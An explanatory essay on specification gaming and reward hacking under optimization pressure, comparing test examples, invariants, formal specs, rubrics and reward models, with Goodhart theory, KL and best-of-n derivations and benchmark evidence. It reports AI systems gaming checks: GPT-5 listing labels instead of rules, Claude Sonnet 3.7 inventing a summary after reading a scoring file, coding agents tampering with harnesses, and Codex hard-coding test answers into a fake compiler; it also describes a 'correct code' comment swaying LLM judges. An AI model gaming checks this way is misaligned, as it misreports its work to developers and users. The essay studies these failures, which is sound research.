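# Which forms of specification hold up best under sustained optimization pressure

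## What is a specification, and what does it mean for one to be gamed?

A specification is an explicit target for a search. In software engineering, it states what a program must do. In machine learning, it is whatever produces the score that training increases. It can be a list of examples, a property that must hold on every run, a theorem, a page of grading instructions, or a second neural network that predicts which answers people will like. A specification rarely matches its author's intent exactly, whether or not that intent is written down, and a long enough search tends to find results that meet the specification but not the intent. Some forms of specification withstand this much longer than others.

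The optimizer is whatever carries out the search. It may be a training run, a program that draws many answers and keeps the best one, a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands), a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs) or a human attacker. The checker is the program, model or person that applies the specification and returns a verdict. An optimizer games a specification when it satisfies the specification in a way the author would reject. This is the problem behind Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. When a model learns to do this in training, people usually call it reward hacking, although *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) points out that some writers use that term for any exploitation of an evaluation,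 during training or after it.

Most of the recent cases come from two ways of training language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the older method, RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its sampled answers score higher with the reward model. The model being trained is called the policy, and developers usually penalise it for drifting from a reference model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the quantity to maximise as the expected reward minus a constant β times the policy's KL divergence, a measure of distance, from the reference model. The newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a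 program that compares the answer with a known one in mathematics or runs a test suite in coding. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its reasoning model this way, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers kept neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen such models get hacked in large-scale training.

### One function, five specifications

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest.

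A quick way to specify a sorting function is to give three input-output pairs, such as the input 3, 1, 2 with the output 1, 2, 3. A lookup table with three entries meets that specification but can't sort any other list. Few programmers would submit one, but trained models produce the equivalent. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of small sets of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), including GPT-5, sometimes just listed each train's label, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". These lists passed a check against the labelled trains. In one case GPT-5 wrote the list in the syntax of a general rule, which made it look like a real answer. Renaming the trains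 before checking catches these answers, because they depend on the old names, while a rule about red cars still works. The models without RLVR training never gave such a list on the same tasks.

An invariant is a property that must hold for every input. If the invariant for a sorting program is "the output is in order", the program can no longer pass by memorising three answers, but it can pass by returning an empty list, which has no elements out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that this happened when MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolving patches, on a buggy sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time.

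A formal statement can close both routes by requiring that, for every input, the output is ordered and is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. A proof that a program meets this requirement covers all lists. But the requirement doesn't limit running time or memory. A program that steps through every possible ordering of the input until it reaches a sorted one satisfies it, although twenty distinct numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, which at a billion a second would take about 77 years in the worst case. An author who cares about either limit has to add a clause, and may not think to do so until they see a program that uses too much time or memory.

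A rubric can cover running time in a word or two. "Full marks for a function that sorts correctly, copes with duplicates and is efficient" is close to what the author would tell a colleague. But a language model then has to judge the code, and text around the code can sway its verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the comment "correct code" at the top of Python programs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 51.0% on the wrong programs and rose from 84.7% to 92.2% on the right ones, because the comment made it more likely to approve both. Newer judges seem much less likely to approve wrong code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware modules. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy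 modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The test measured ordinary error, so it doesn't show how the same judges would handle code tuned to get their approval.

A reward model has no written rule. When trained on people's choices between pairs of sorting functions, it learns whatever features went along with being chosen, and people can be swayed too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether machine-written conditions on a function's output were correct. Vague comments cut their odds of a right answer to 0.58 times the odds with exact comments, and left them more confident than no comment did. A reward model trained on such judgments could learn to reward reassuring comments, and a policy trained against it would then add them to wrong code.

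Researchers dispute whether RLHF does this in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people that wrong answers and programs were right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, suspect that major bugs in the training setup account for much of that result, and found no support for the result in the one experiment they corrected. A persuasive comment could plausibly fool a reward model, but the evidence that models learn to write such comments unprompted during training is still weak.

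### Where gaming enters

If gaming is defined by what a specification's author would reject, identifying it requires judgement. The standard definition, from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate such behaviour from a welcome surprise, such as the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Under the working test used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, an action is gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Neither definition depends on what the optimizer knew. NIST, the US standards institute, took the same approach to AI evaluations in November 2025, using the evaluator's intent as the criterion regardless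 of whether the model should have understood it. This seems right for comparing targets, since one definition can then cover both evolved patches and language models.

An optimizer can exploit the specification itself, the checker's verdict, or access to things it should never have been able to reach. Each case needs a different repair, so it is useful to distinguish them.

A specification gap is a difference between what the specification requires and what its author intended. In a robot task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over. The checker measured the height correctly, so a more accurate measurement would not have helped. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately builds the same kind of gap into language-model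 training. The task is to replace each digit of a string according to a rule, but the verifier checks only the last pair. It never rejects a correct answer, but it gives the same reward to an answer with errors everywhere else.

A checker error is a verdict that misapplies the specification as written. In another of Krakovna's cases, an agent had to grasp an object while a human evaluator watched through a camera. It learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The instruction "grasp the object" was good, but the evaluator got the verdict wrong. GPT-4o made the same kind of error when it approved a broken program because of a two-word comment. The checker needs a better view or more skill in cases like these, and rewording the target does little to help.

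An access failure occurs when the optimizer reaches the checker, the tests or the answer and passes without doing the task. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that scored evolved programs by comparing their output with target files. One program deleted the files, which caused the scoring function to give perfect marks to it and every other program. Coding agents have far more ways to do this. NIST lists models that altered tests or scoring code, looked up benchmark answers online, or searched the project's version history and found a bug's future fix.

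An agent that tampers with its evaluation harness can still fail the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, reports how the team's agents behaved in coding tasks whose environments the team had already hardened. The agents tampered with the harness in 8.25% of runs, and 41% of those runs passed, compared with an average of 60%. They retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of runs, and 72% of those passed. Agents may tamper when they are already failing, but these correlations cannot establish whether they do.

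Real cases can fit more than one category. Deleting the target files would have gained nothing if the scoring function had treated a missing file as a failure, so that access failure also depended on a checker error. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to summarise an article whose file was empty, and the prompt disclosed that the check would look only for an answer to every task in the right basic format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring file and then summarised the nonexistent article. This is a specification gap because the invented summary passed by meeting the format rule, although reading the scoring file looks like an access failure.

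A learned reward model makes it even harder to separate gaps in the target from checker errors, because no written specification exists apart from the score. A wrong score is both at once, and the only checker errors that can be separated out are the human labellers' mistakes. Wang and colleagues instead classify gaming by whether the policy exploits surface features, reasoning shortcuts, the evaluator or the environment. Their environment level is close to access failure. The other levels leave open whether the verdict followed the specification, which determines where the repair is needed.

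### Measuring how hard an optimizer pushes

A specification that holds up over ten attempts may fail over ten million, so a claim that it held up means little without the amount of optimization pressure applied. The simplest unit is the number of samples drawn. An adaptive query applies more pressure than an independent sample because it can use the response to the previous query. In a coding test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, where one unit test expected a wrong output, models had three attempts and saw the expected and actual outputs after each, so they could copy the wrong value straight into the program. Fuzzing is measured in executions of the program under test. Training is measured in steps, each of which can include many samples. By the figures in *DeepSeek-R1*, training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 10,400 steps with 512 sampled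 answers in each, or about 5.3 million graded answers.

All of these measure effort. Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far that effort has moved a language model. They calculate how many times likelier an answer is under the optimized policy than under the starting policy, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average it over the optimized policy's answers. The result is zero if the policies are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. For example, if the optimized policy always gives one particular answer that the starting model gave once in a thousand tries, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

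For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting model can be calculated exactly if no two answers tie. Each answer has a percentile u among the starting model's answers, ranked by score. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the likelihood ratio because the uniform density is 1. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000, this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went as far as n = 60,000, which gives about 10 nats, only about four more for sixty times as many samples.

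Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. It is nearly exact when repeated samples are unlikely, but can be far too high otherwise. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit. Pass/fail tests also cap the divergence. If half of a model's sorting functions pass the tests, sampling until one passes can move the model at most log 2 from where it began, so the sample count overstates the pressure.

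Comparisons between kinds of optimizer are even less reliable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve true quality and to ruin it, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two. Some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal with almost no divergence. Fuzzing effort, which is counted in executions, cannot be converted into nats of KL divergence.

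### Satisfying a specification and violating it

A training run searches for a program that will pass, and the easiest one to find is enough. A fuzzer or an attacker starts with a fixed program and searches for an input that makes it violate the specification.

The sorting function shows that testing a program against its specification may reveal little about whether the specification can be gamed, and vice versa. If a fuzzer tests the program that always returns an empty list against the invariant "the output is in order", it will never find a violation, because an empty list is always in order. This is evidence that the program meets its specification on the inputs tried, but not that the specification captures what anybody wanted. An optimizer searching for an easy way to pass will probe that second question. Conversely, a policy that games the three sorting examples exposes a poor target,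 but doesn't show whether a carefully written sorting library has a bug.

When a checker is software, a candidate solution can pass by making the checker misbehave. Records of how parsers, simulators and proof tools withstand attack are therefore evidence of how well they would work as checkers in training. Lehman and colleagues describe an early case in which an optimizer exploited a bug in a simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software that would bring landing aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier, and got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero. Feldt went on to propose evolution as a method of software testing.

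## What does theory predict about which targets survive optimization?

Feldt's controllers got their scores with forces far outside the range of an ordinary landing. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this extremal Goodhart, one of four ways in which optimizing a measure can stop it from tracking the goal. Later work has specified some of the conditions for such failures precisely enough to predict which targets should last.

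### Four ways to lose the goal

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, so the winners are worse than they look. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it does little harm in this simple case because a higher-scoring answer is still better on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone, and calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat because the selector can discount the scores.

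Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous because the relation between score and goal changes at the extremes. A simple model that fits ordinary cases may fail far from them, or an instrument may stop working properly, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Both failures are hard to predict from ordinary cases.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure without affecting whatever made it informative. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy can then earn reward by padding its answers. In the extreme case, someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Access failures also fit this category. For example, the program that deleted its target files in effect set its own score.

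Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such behaviour, so they did not expect their measured curves for reward models to capture it. They warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

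These effects often occur together, and listing them doesn't predict which targets they will affect. Predicting that requires a definition of what makes a target safe to optimize.

### Why nearly every target can be gamed in principle

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strict definition of hackability. It compares a proxy, which is the score the optimizer sees, with the true reward, which is the score that reflects what the specification's author intended. The pair is hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy score than another but a lower expected true reward. If no two policies differ in this way, the pair is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy score never lowers the expected true reward.

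Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, provided the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't.

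This no longer holds when behaviour can be random. A robot that always cleans only the attic averages 1 point under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, averages 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse robot higher.

The general proof also relies on small shifts in behaviour. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two reward functions weight behaviour in essentially the same way, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies leaves room for small changes in every direction, two reward functions that are unhackable on it must rank all its policies identically, unless one of them is constant. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly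 deterministic policies are considered, because those sets leave the same room. It applies directly to language models because they sample their answers. For a pass/fail test to be unhackable, its author would have to value all passing answers equally, and all failing answers equally. A test that checks only whether a sorting function works is therefore hackable if its author prefers fast functions to slow ones.

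Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line. With only two policies, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or score them equally, so no proxy can be simpler than the true reward and still be informative.

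The definition is too strict to predict which targets will last, as Skalse and colleagues concede. Nearly every target fails it. It also counts pairs of policies that no optimizer is likely to find, such as a pair in which one policy has a dishwashing robot neglect the dishes and solve climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a weaker definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer needs to know. Whether a proxy is hackable in this sense depends on what it leaves out and where its errors fall.

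### Qualities the target leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omission using a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

One example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each of those to about 7.1 and cuts the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The designer values everything this objective rewards, but the omitted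 attributes fall because they use resources that could raise the score.

A floor at zero limits the loss. The theorem covers cases where the loss can go much further, and it requires two conditions. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Second, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it takes, are typically enough to meet the second condition. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level.

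The proof starts from the state with the best proxy score among all those with acceptable utility. The robot can always improve that score by reducing an omitted attribute a little further to increase a measured one, so complete optimization must end in a state with unacceptable utility.

How well this result applies to code or prose depends on how much the qualities compete. Correctness and readability in a sorting function compete only weakly, so optimizing a target that omits readability may leave it roughly unchanged. Careful checking and speed compete much more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the damage is avoidable if the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, or if a person keeps revising the objective and the robot neither moves too fast nor wastes resources.

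*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents that use tools. From assumptions that include limited resources and limited evaluation, it proves that an optimized agent puts too little effort into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover. It also proves that coverage falls toward zero as tools are added, because the number of possible interactions between tools (twenty tools make 190 pairs) grows faster than the evaluation budget. The weak point is the assumption that these interactions keep adding qualities worth measuring, since many pairs of tools may never affect each other in a way that matters.

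### Pass/fail and graded scores

Omission explains why exploits exist, but not how quickly an optimizer will take them up. For that, it helps that training with a KL penalty has a known ideal solution. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each answer y the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model, r(y) is its score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the score as evidence. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, the formula is the same for human preferences and for checkable answers, and only the source of r differs. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and so more optimization pressure.

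Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z, so the odds between the two answers are their starting odds times exp(score gap/β). *GARDO* (2025) uses this ratio to explain reward hacking in image generators.

Now suppose that a model solves a task honestly 20% of the time, produces an exploit 1% of the time and fails otherwise. Under a pass/fail target, honest answers and exploits both score 1, so their odds stay at 20 to 1 for every β, and exploits always make up 1/21, or 4.8%, of accepted answers. As β grows and failures disappear, exploits rise from 1% of all answers toward 4.8%, and the KL divergence approaches −log 0.21, or about 1.56 nats.

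A graded target behaves differently if it slightly overrates the exploits. If exploits score 1.1, honest answers 1.0 and failures 0, the odds of an exploit against an honest answer are (1/20) · exp(0.1/β). These odds reach one to one when β = 0.1/log 20, or about 0.033.

| β | Exploits among accepted answers, pass/fail | Exploits among accepted answers, graded |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.8% | 4.8% |
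| 0.1 | 4.8% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 27% |
| 0.033 | 4.8% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 4.8% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 4.8% | 99.9% |

At β = 0.1, only about one answer in 6,300 fails, so the task looks solved. Nearly all further optimization pressure goes into replacing honest answers with exploits. Making exploits rarer at the start helps little, because the β at which they become as common as honest answers depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. If exploits began at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, that β would still be about a quarter as large.

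Best-of-n sampling is even more vulnerable to exploits because it uses only the order of the scores, so an exploit scoring 1.001 would be selected as often as one scoring 1.1. An exploit is selected whenever one appears among the n samples, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n and passes one half at n = 69. Under pass/fail scoring, picking at random among the passing samples keeps the probability of selecting an exploit at 1/21.

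Pass/fail is not better in general, because grading magnifies whatever differences the scores contain. Grading helps when honest work scores highest and hurts when some exploit does. If the graded target gave exploits 0.9 instead of 1.1, their share at β = 0.033 would fall to about 0.2%, while pass/fail would still leave 4.8%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the harmful case in an exactly solvable toy problem. Under one flawed proxy, best-of-n first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then drove it toward 0.10 as selection settled on a single bad answer. Another proxy most overrated an answer that was already common, and true reward fell from the start.

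The pass/fail result also depends on honest answers being available. If the model never solves the task honestly, every answer that passes is an exploit, whatever β is and however rare exploits were before optimization. If exploits start at one in a million answers and there are no honest solutions, optimizing a pass/fail target at β = 0.05 raises them to about 99.8% of all answers. Very hard tasks come close to this. If 0.1% of answers are honest successes and 1% are exploits, exploits make up 91% of what passes. Researchers can therefore use impossible tasks to expose gaming that they would miss on easier tasks.

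The derivation's main omission is the discovery of new exploits. It only reweights fixed starting probabilities, so an exploit that the starting model almost never produces stays negligible under pass/fail as long as honest answers are common. Real training updates parameters shared across all answers and tasks. Reward for a mild exploit can therefore make a more flagrant one more likely, and a habit learned on tasks with no honest solutions may spread to tasks that have them. The 1/21 figure describes how far selection amplifies exploits already present, and a training run that finds new ones can exceed it.

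Real training may not preserve the proportions among passing answers either. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the ideal solution approaches the starting model restricted to passing answers, so those answers keep their relative odds. But a network may be unable to represent that distribution, and concentrating on a few passing answers is much easier. In his toy example, a model wrote sequences of three symbols, seeing only the previous symbol when choosing the next, and passed if the first symbol matched the last. With a weak penalty, it put 99.6% of its probability on one of the nine passing sequences. Such a collapse could take the share of exploits from 1/21 to almost none or almost all. An exploit that works unchanged on many tasks may well have the advantage, since it is easy to repeat.

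Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, raises the probability of passing the verifier above its starting value. This supports the prediction that failures give way to passes, but in the theorem, an exploit that passes is also a success.

### When the errors have heavy tails

In the graded example, the exploit's advantage was only 0.1. A learned or open-ended score may have no upper limit, in which case the frequency of very large errors matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true value plus error. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. The paper proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score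 and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 answers raises the average by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats. Under heavy tails, a small KL divergence is therefore no evidence that a high score is genuine. Almost all of the policy's answers are unchanged, so true value need not have improved at all. However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues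 think training is more likely to increase both score and divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove a much more hopeful result for light tails. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit. Unlike the heavy-tail theorem, this one requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. In their example, errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers, with true values between −1 and 1, have any error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting true value at 0. It should be 1, because an answer near the top of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score, but improvement stops either way. Since the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed,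 they suspect that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction between thin and thick tails, and finds that a sufficiently thick power-law error makes score and goal negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two cases. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for the score still raises the goal without limit, whatever the correlation between them. If the error varies more, selection can lower the goal. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the goal falls on average by a quarter of a point for each point of score. A judge that greatly overrates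 bad answers could produce this pattern even if neither the goal nor the error has a heavy tail.

Their other case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. This is one constructed example, but it shows that thinner tails are not always safer. It also matters whether the large errors fall on bad answers.

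A different penalty can remove the worst of the heavy-tail problem. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a rare answer common much more heavily. They prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores, capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the average score can rise. To test this, they artificially thickened the tails by raising a reward model's scores to powers as high as ten. They measured quality with a stronger reward model that wasn't used in training. Quality rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty. The bound limits score inflation but doesn't make the top-scoring answers any better. In the example with exploits at 1.1, the optimum still consists entirely of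 exploits when the Rényi divergence is capped at 4.6 nats.

Zhang and colleagues' transformation leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same answer with or without it. The shape of the score distribution therefore doesn't determine whether best-of-n is safe. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses that shape to decide, prompt by prompt, how far to trust high scores, which requires no labelled answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead measures how true quality changes with an answer's rank, and uses the result to decide how many samples to draw. This test is more direct, but someone must first label the quality of a set of answers.

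Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case, and a pass/fail score is bounded by construction. But a bounded score can't register some differences that matter. In their example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Predictions to test

These results are idealised, but they commit to several things that experiments could contradict:

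- A target that covers every input should leave an optimizer only the omitted qualities to exploit. One that checks a sample of inputs should also show a gap between checked and fresh inputs, and the gap should grow with pressure.
- Under pass/fail scoring, harder selection should leave the share of exploits among accepted answers roughly constant, unless honest solutions are scarce or training finds new exploits. Under graded scoring, quality should rise and then fall wherever an exploit outscores honest work.
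- Scores with heavy-tailed errors should allow gaming at small KL divergence. Thin tails should hold up longer, provided that the large errors don't fall mainly on bad answers.
- The fewer qualities a target omits, the less it should lose under pressure, especially if the omitted ones compete with the measured ones for effort or resources.
- An optimizer that can reach its checker should be able to game any form of target, including a formal proof.

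## How do examples and test suites fail?

A test suite specifies what a program does only on the inputs it tests. Suppose a function answers yes or no for each of 1,024 possible inputs. There are 2^1024 such functions, and testing each new input halves the number that remain, so 100 tests leave 2^924. The remaining functions agree on the tested inputs but include every possible combination of answers on the other 924.

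Tests work in ordinary programming because programmers try to write general code rather than pick at random from the programs that would pass, and a mistake in general code tends to show up on many inputs. Passing many randomly chosen tests is also decent evidence that failures are rare. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 300 such tests is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Searching over many programs weakens this evidence. If an optimizer tries 100 programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, about five will pass all 300 tests by luck. If the programs don't depend on the tests, adding relatively few tests fixes this. About 1,700 are enough to keep the chance that any of a million such programs passes them all below 5%. But an optimizer that has access to the tests can pass any number of them with a long enough lookup table.

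### Program repair

Automated program repair had this problem well before language models did. GenProg, the system whose patch made a sorting program return empty lists, had reportedly repaired 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and found that for 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. These were checker errors, because some test scripts checked only that the program exited without signalling an error. For the other 18 defects, GenProg had patches that gave the right output on the test inputs, but it had a correct patch for only 2.

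Of the 110 passing patches that Qi and colleagues confirmed, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Some removed features that users wanted, and some introduced buffer overflows. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, more than GenProg in both cases.

Stronger tests blocked GenProg's incorrect patches but didn't lead it to correct ones. When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely construct a correct patch. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's search space. When a system can't construct a correct patch, a stronger test suite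 can only make it fail visibly instead of passing with an incorrect one. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly reports that, for 224 Java bugs, extra generated tests changed the patches but were not effective at making incorrect ones correct.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used a second test suite to measure overfitting. They collected 998 buggy versions of six short programs from a beginners' C course. The instructor had written six to nine tests for each program, and the researchers built an independent suite that covered every branch of a reference solution. Patches from the repair tool GenProg that passed every instructor test used in the repair passed a median of 75% of the second suite, and a mean of 68.7%. Using more of the instructor's tests produced better patches. If a program already passed most of its tests, a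 patch was more likely to break working behaviour than to fix anything. The students also overfitted to the tests, and the repair tools did no worse than the students.

### Single features and combinations

Coding agents write much larger programs than GenProg could repair. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 30 tasks, from a JSON parser whose reference version has about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a visible test suite, averaging 59 tests that each exercise one feature. A held-out suite, averaging 93 tests, combines the features. For an SQL database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out query may need all three at once. The specification already requires these combinations, and the reference program passes both suites.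 *SpecBench* measures the gap between the suites as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

Across about 2,000 runs, scores on the visible tests were close to the ceiling, while scores on the held-out tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. However, size is a crude predictor of the gap, with an R-squared of 0.21.

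Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to interactions, which multiply faster than features do. Ten features form 45 pairs, and forty form 780. The visible suites also barely grew with the programs, averaging 53 tests for the smallest group of tasks and 54 for the largest, whose reference programs were nine times as long. Some of the trend may therefore come from having fewer tests relative to program size, and SpecBench can't separate that from the effect of size itself.

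The most blatant exploit came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line hash table. Its "compiler" looked up each program it received and emitted code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table because it ranked candidates by their scores on the visible tests.

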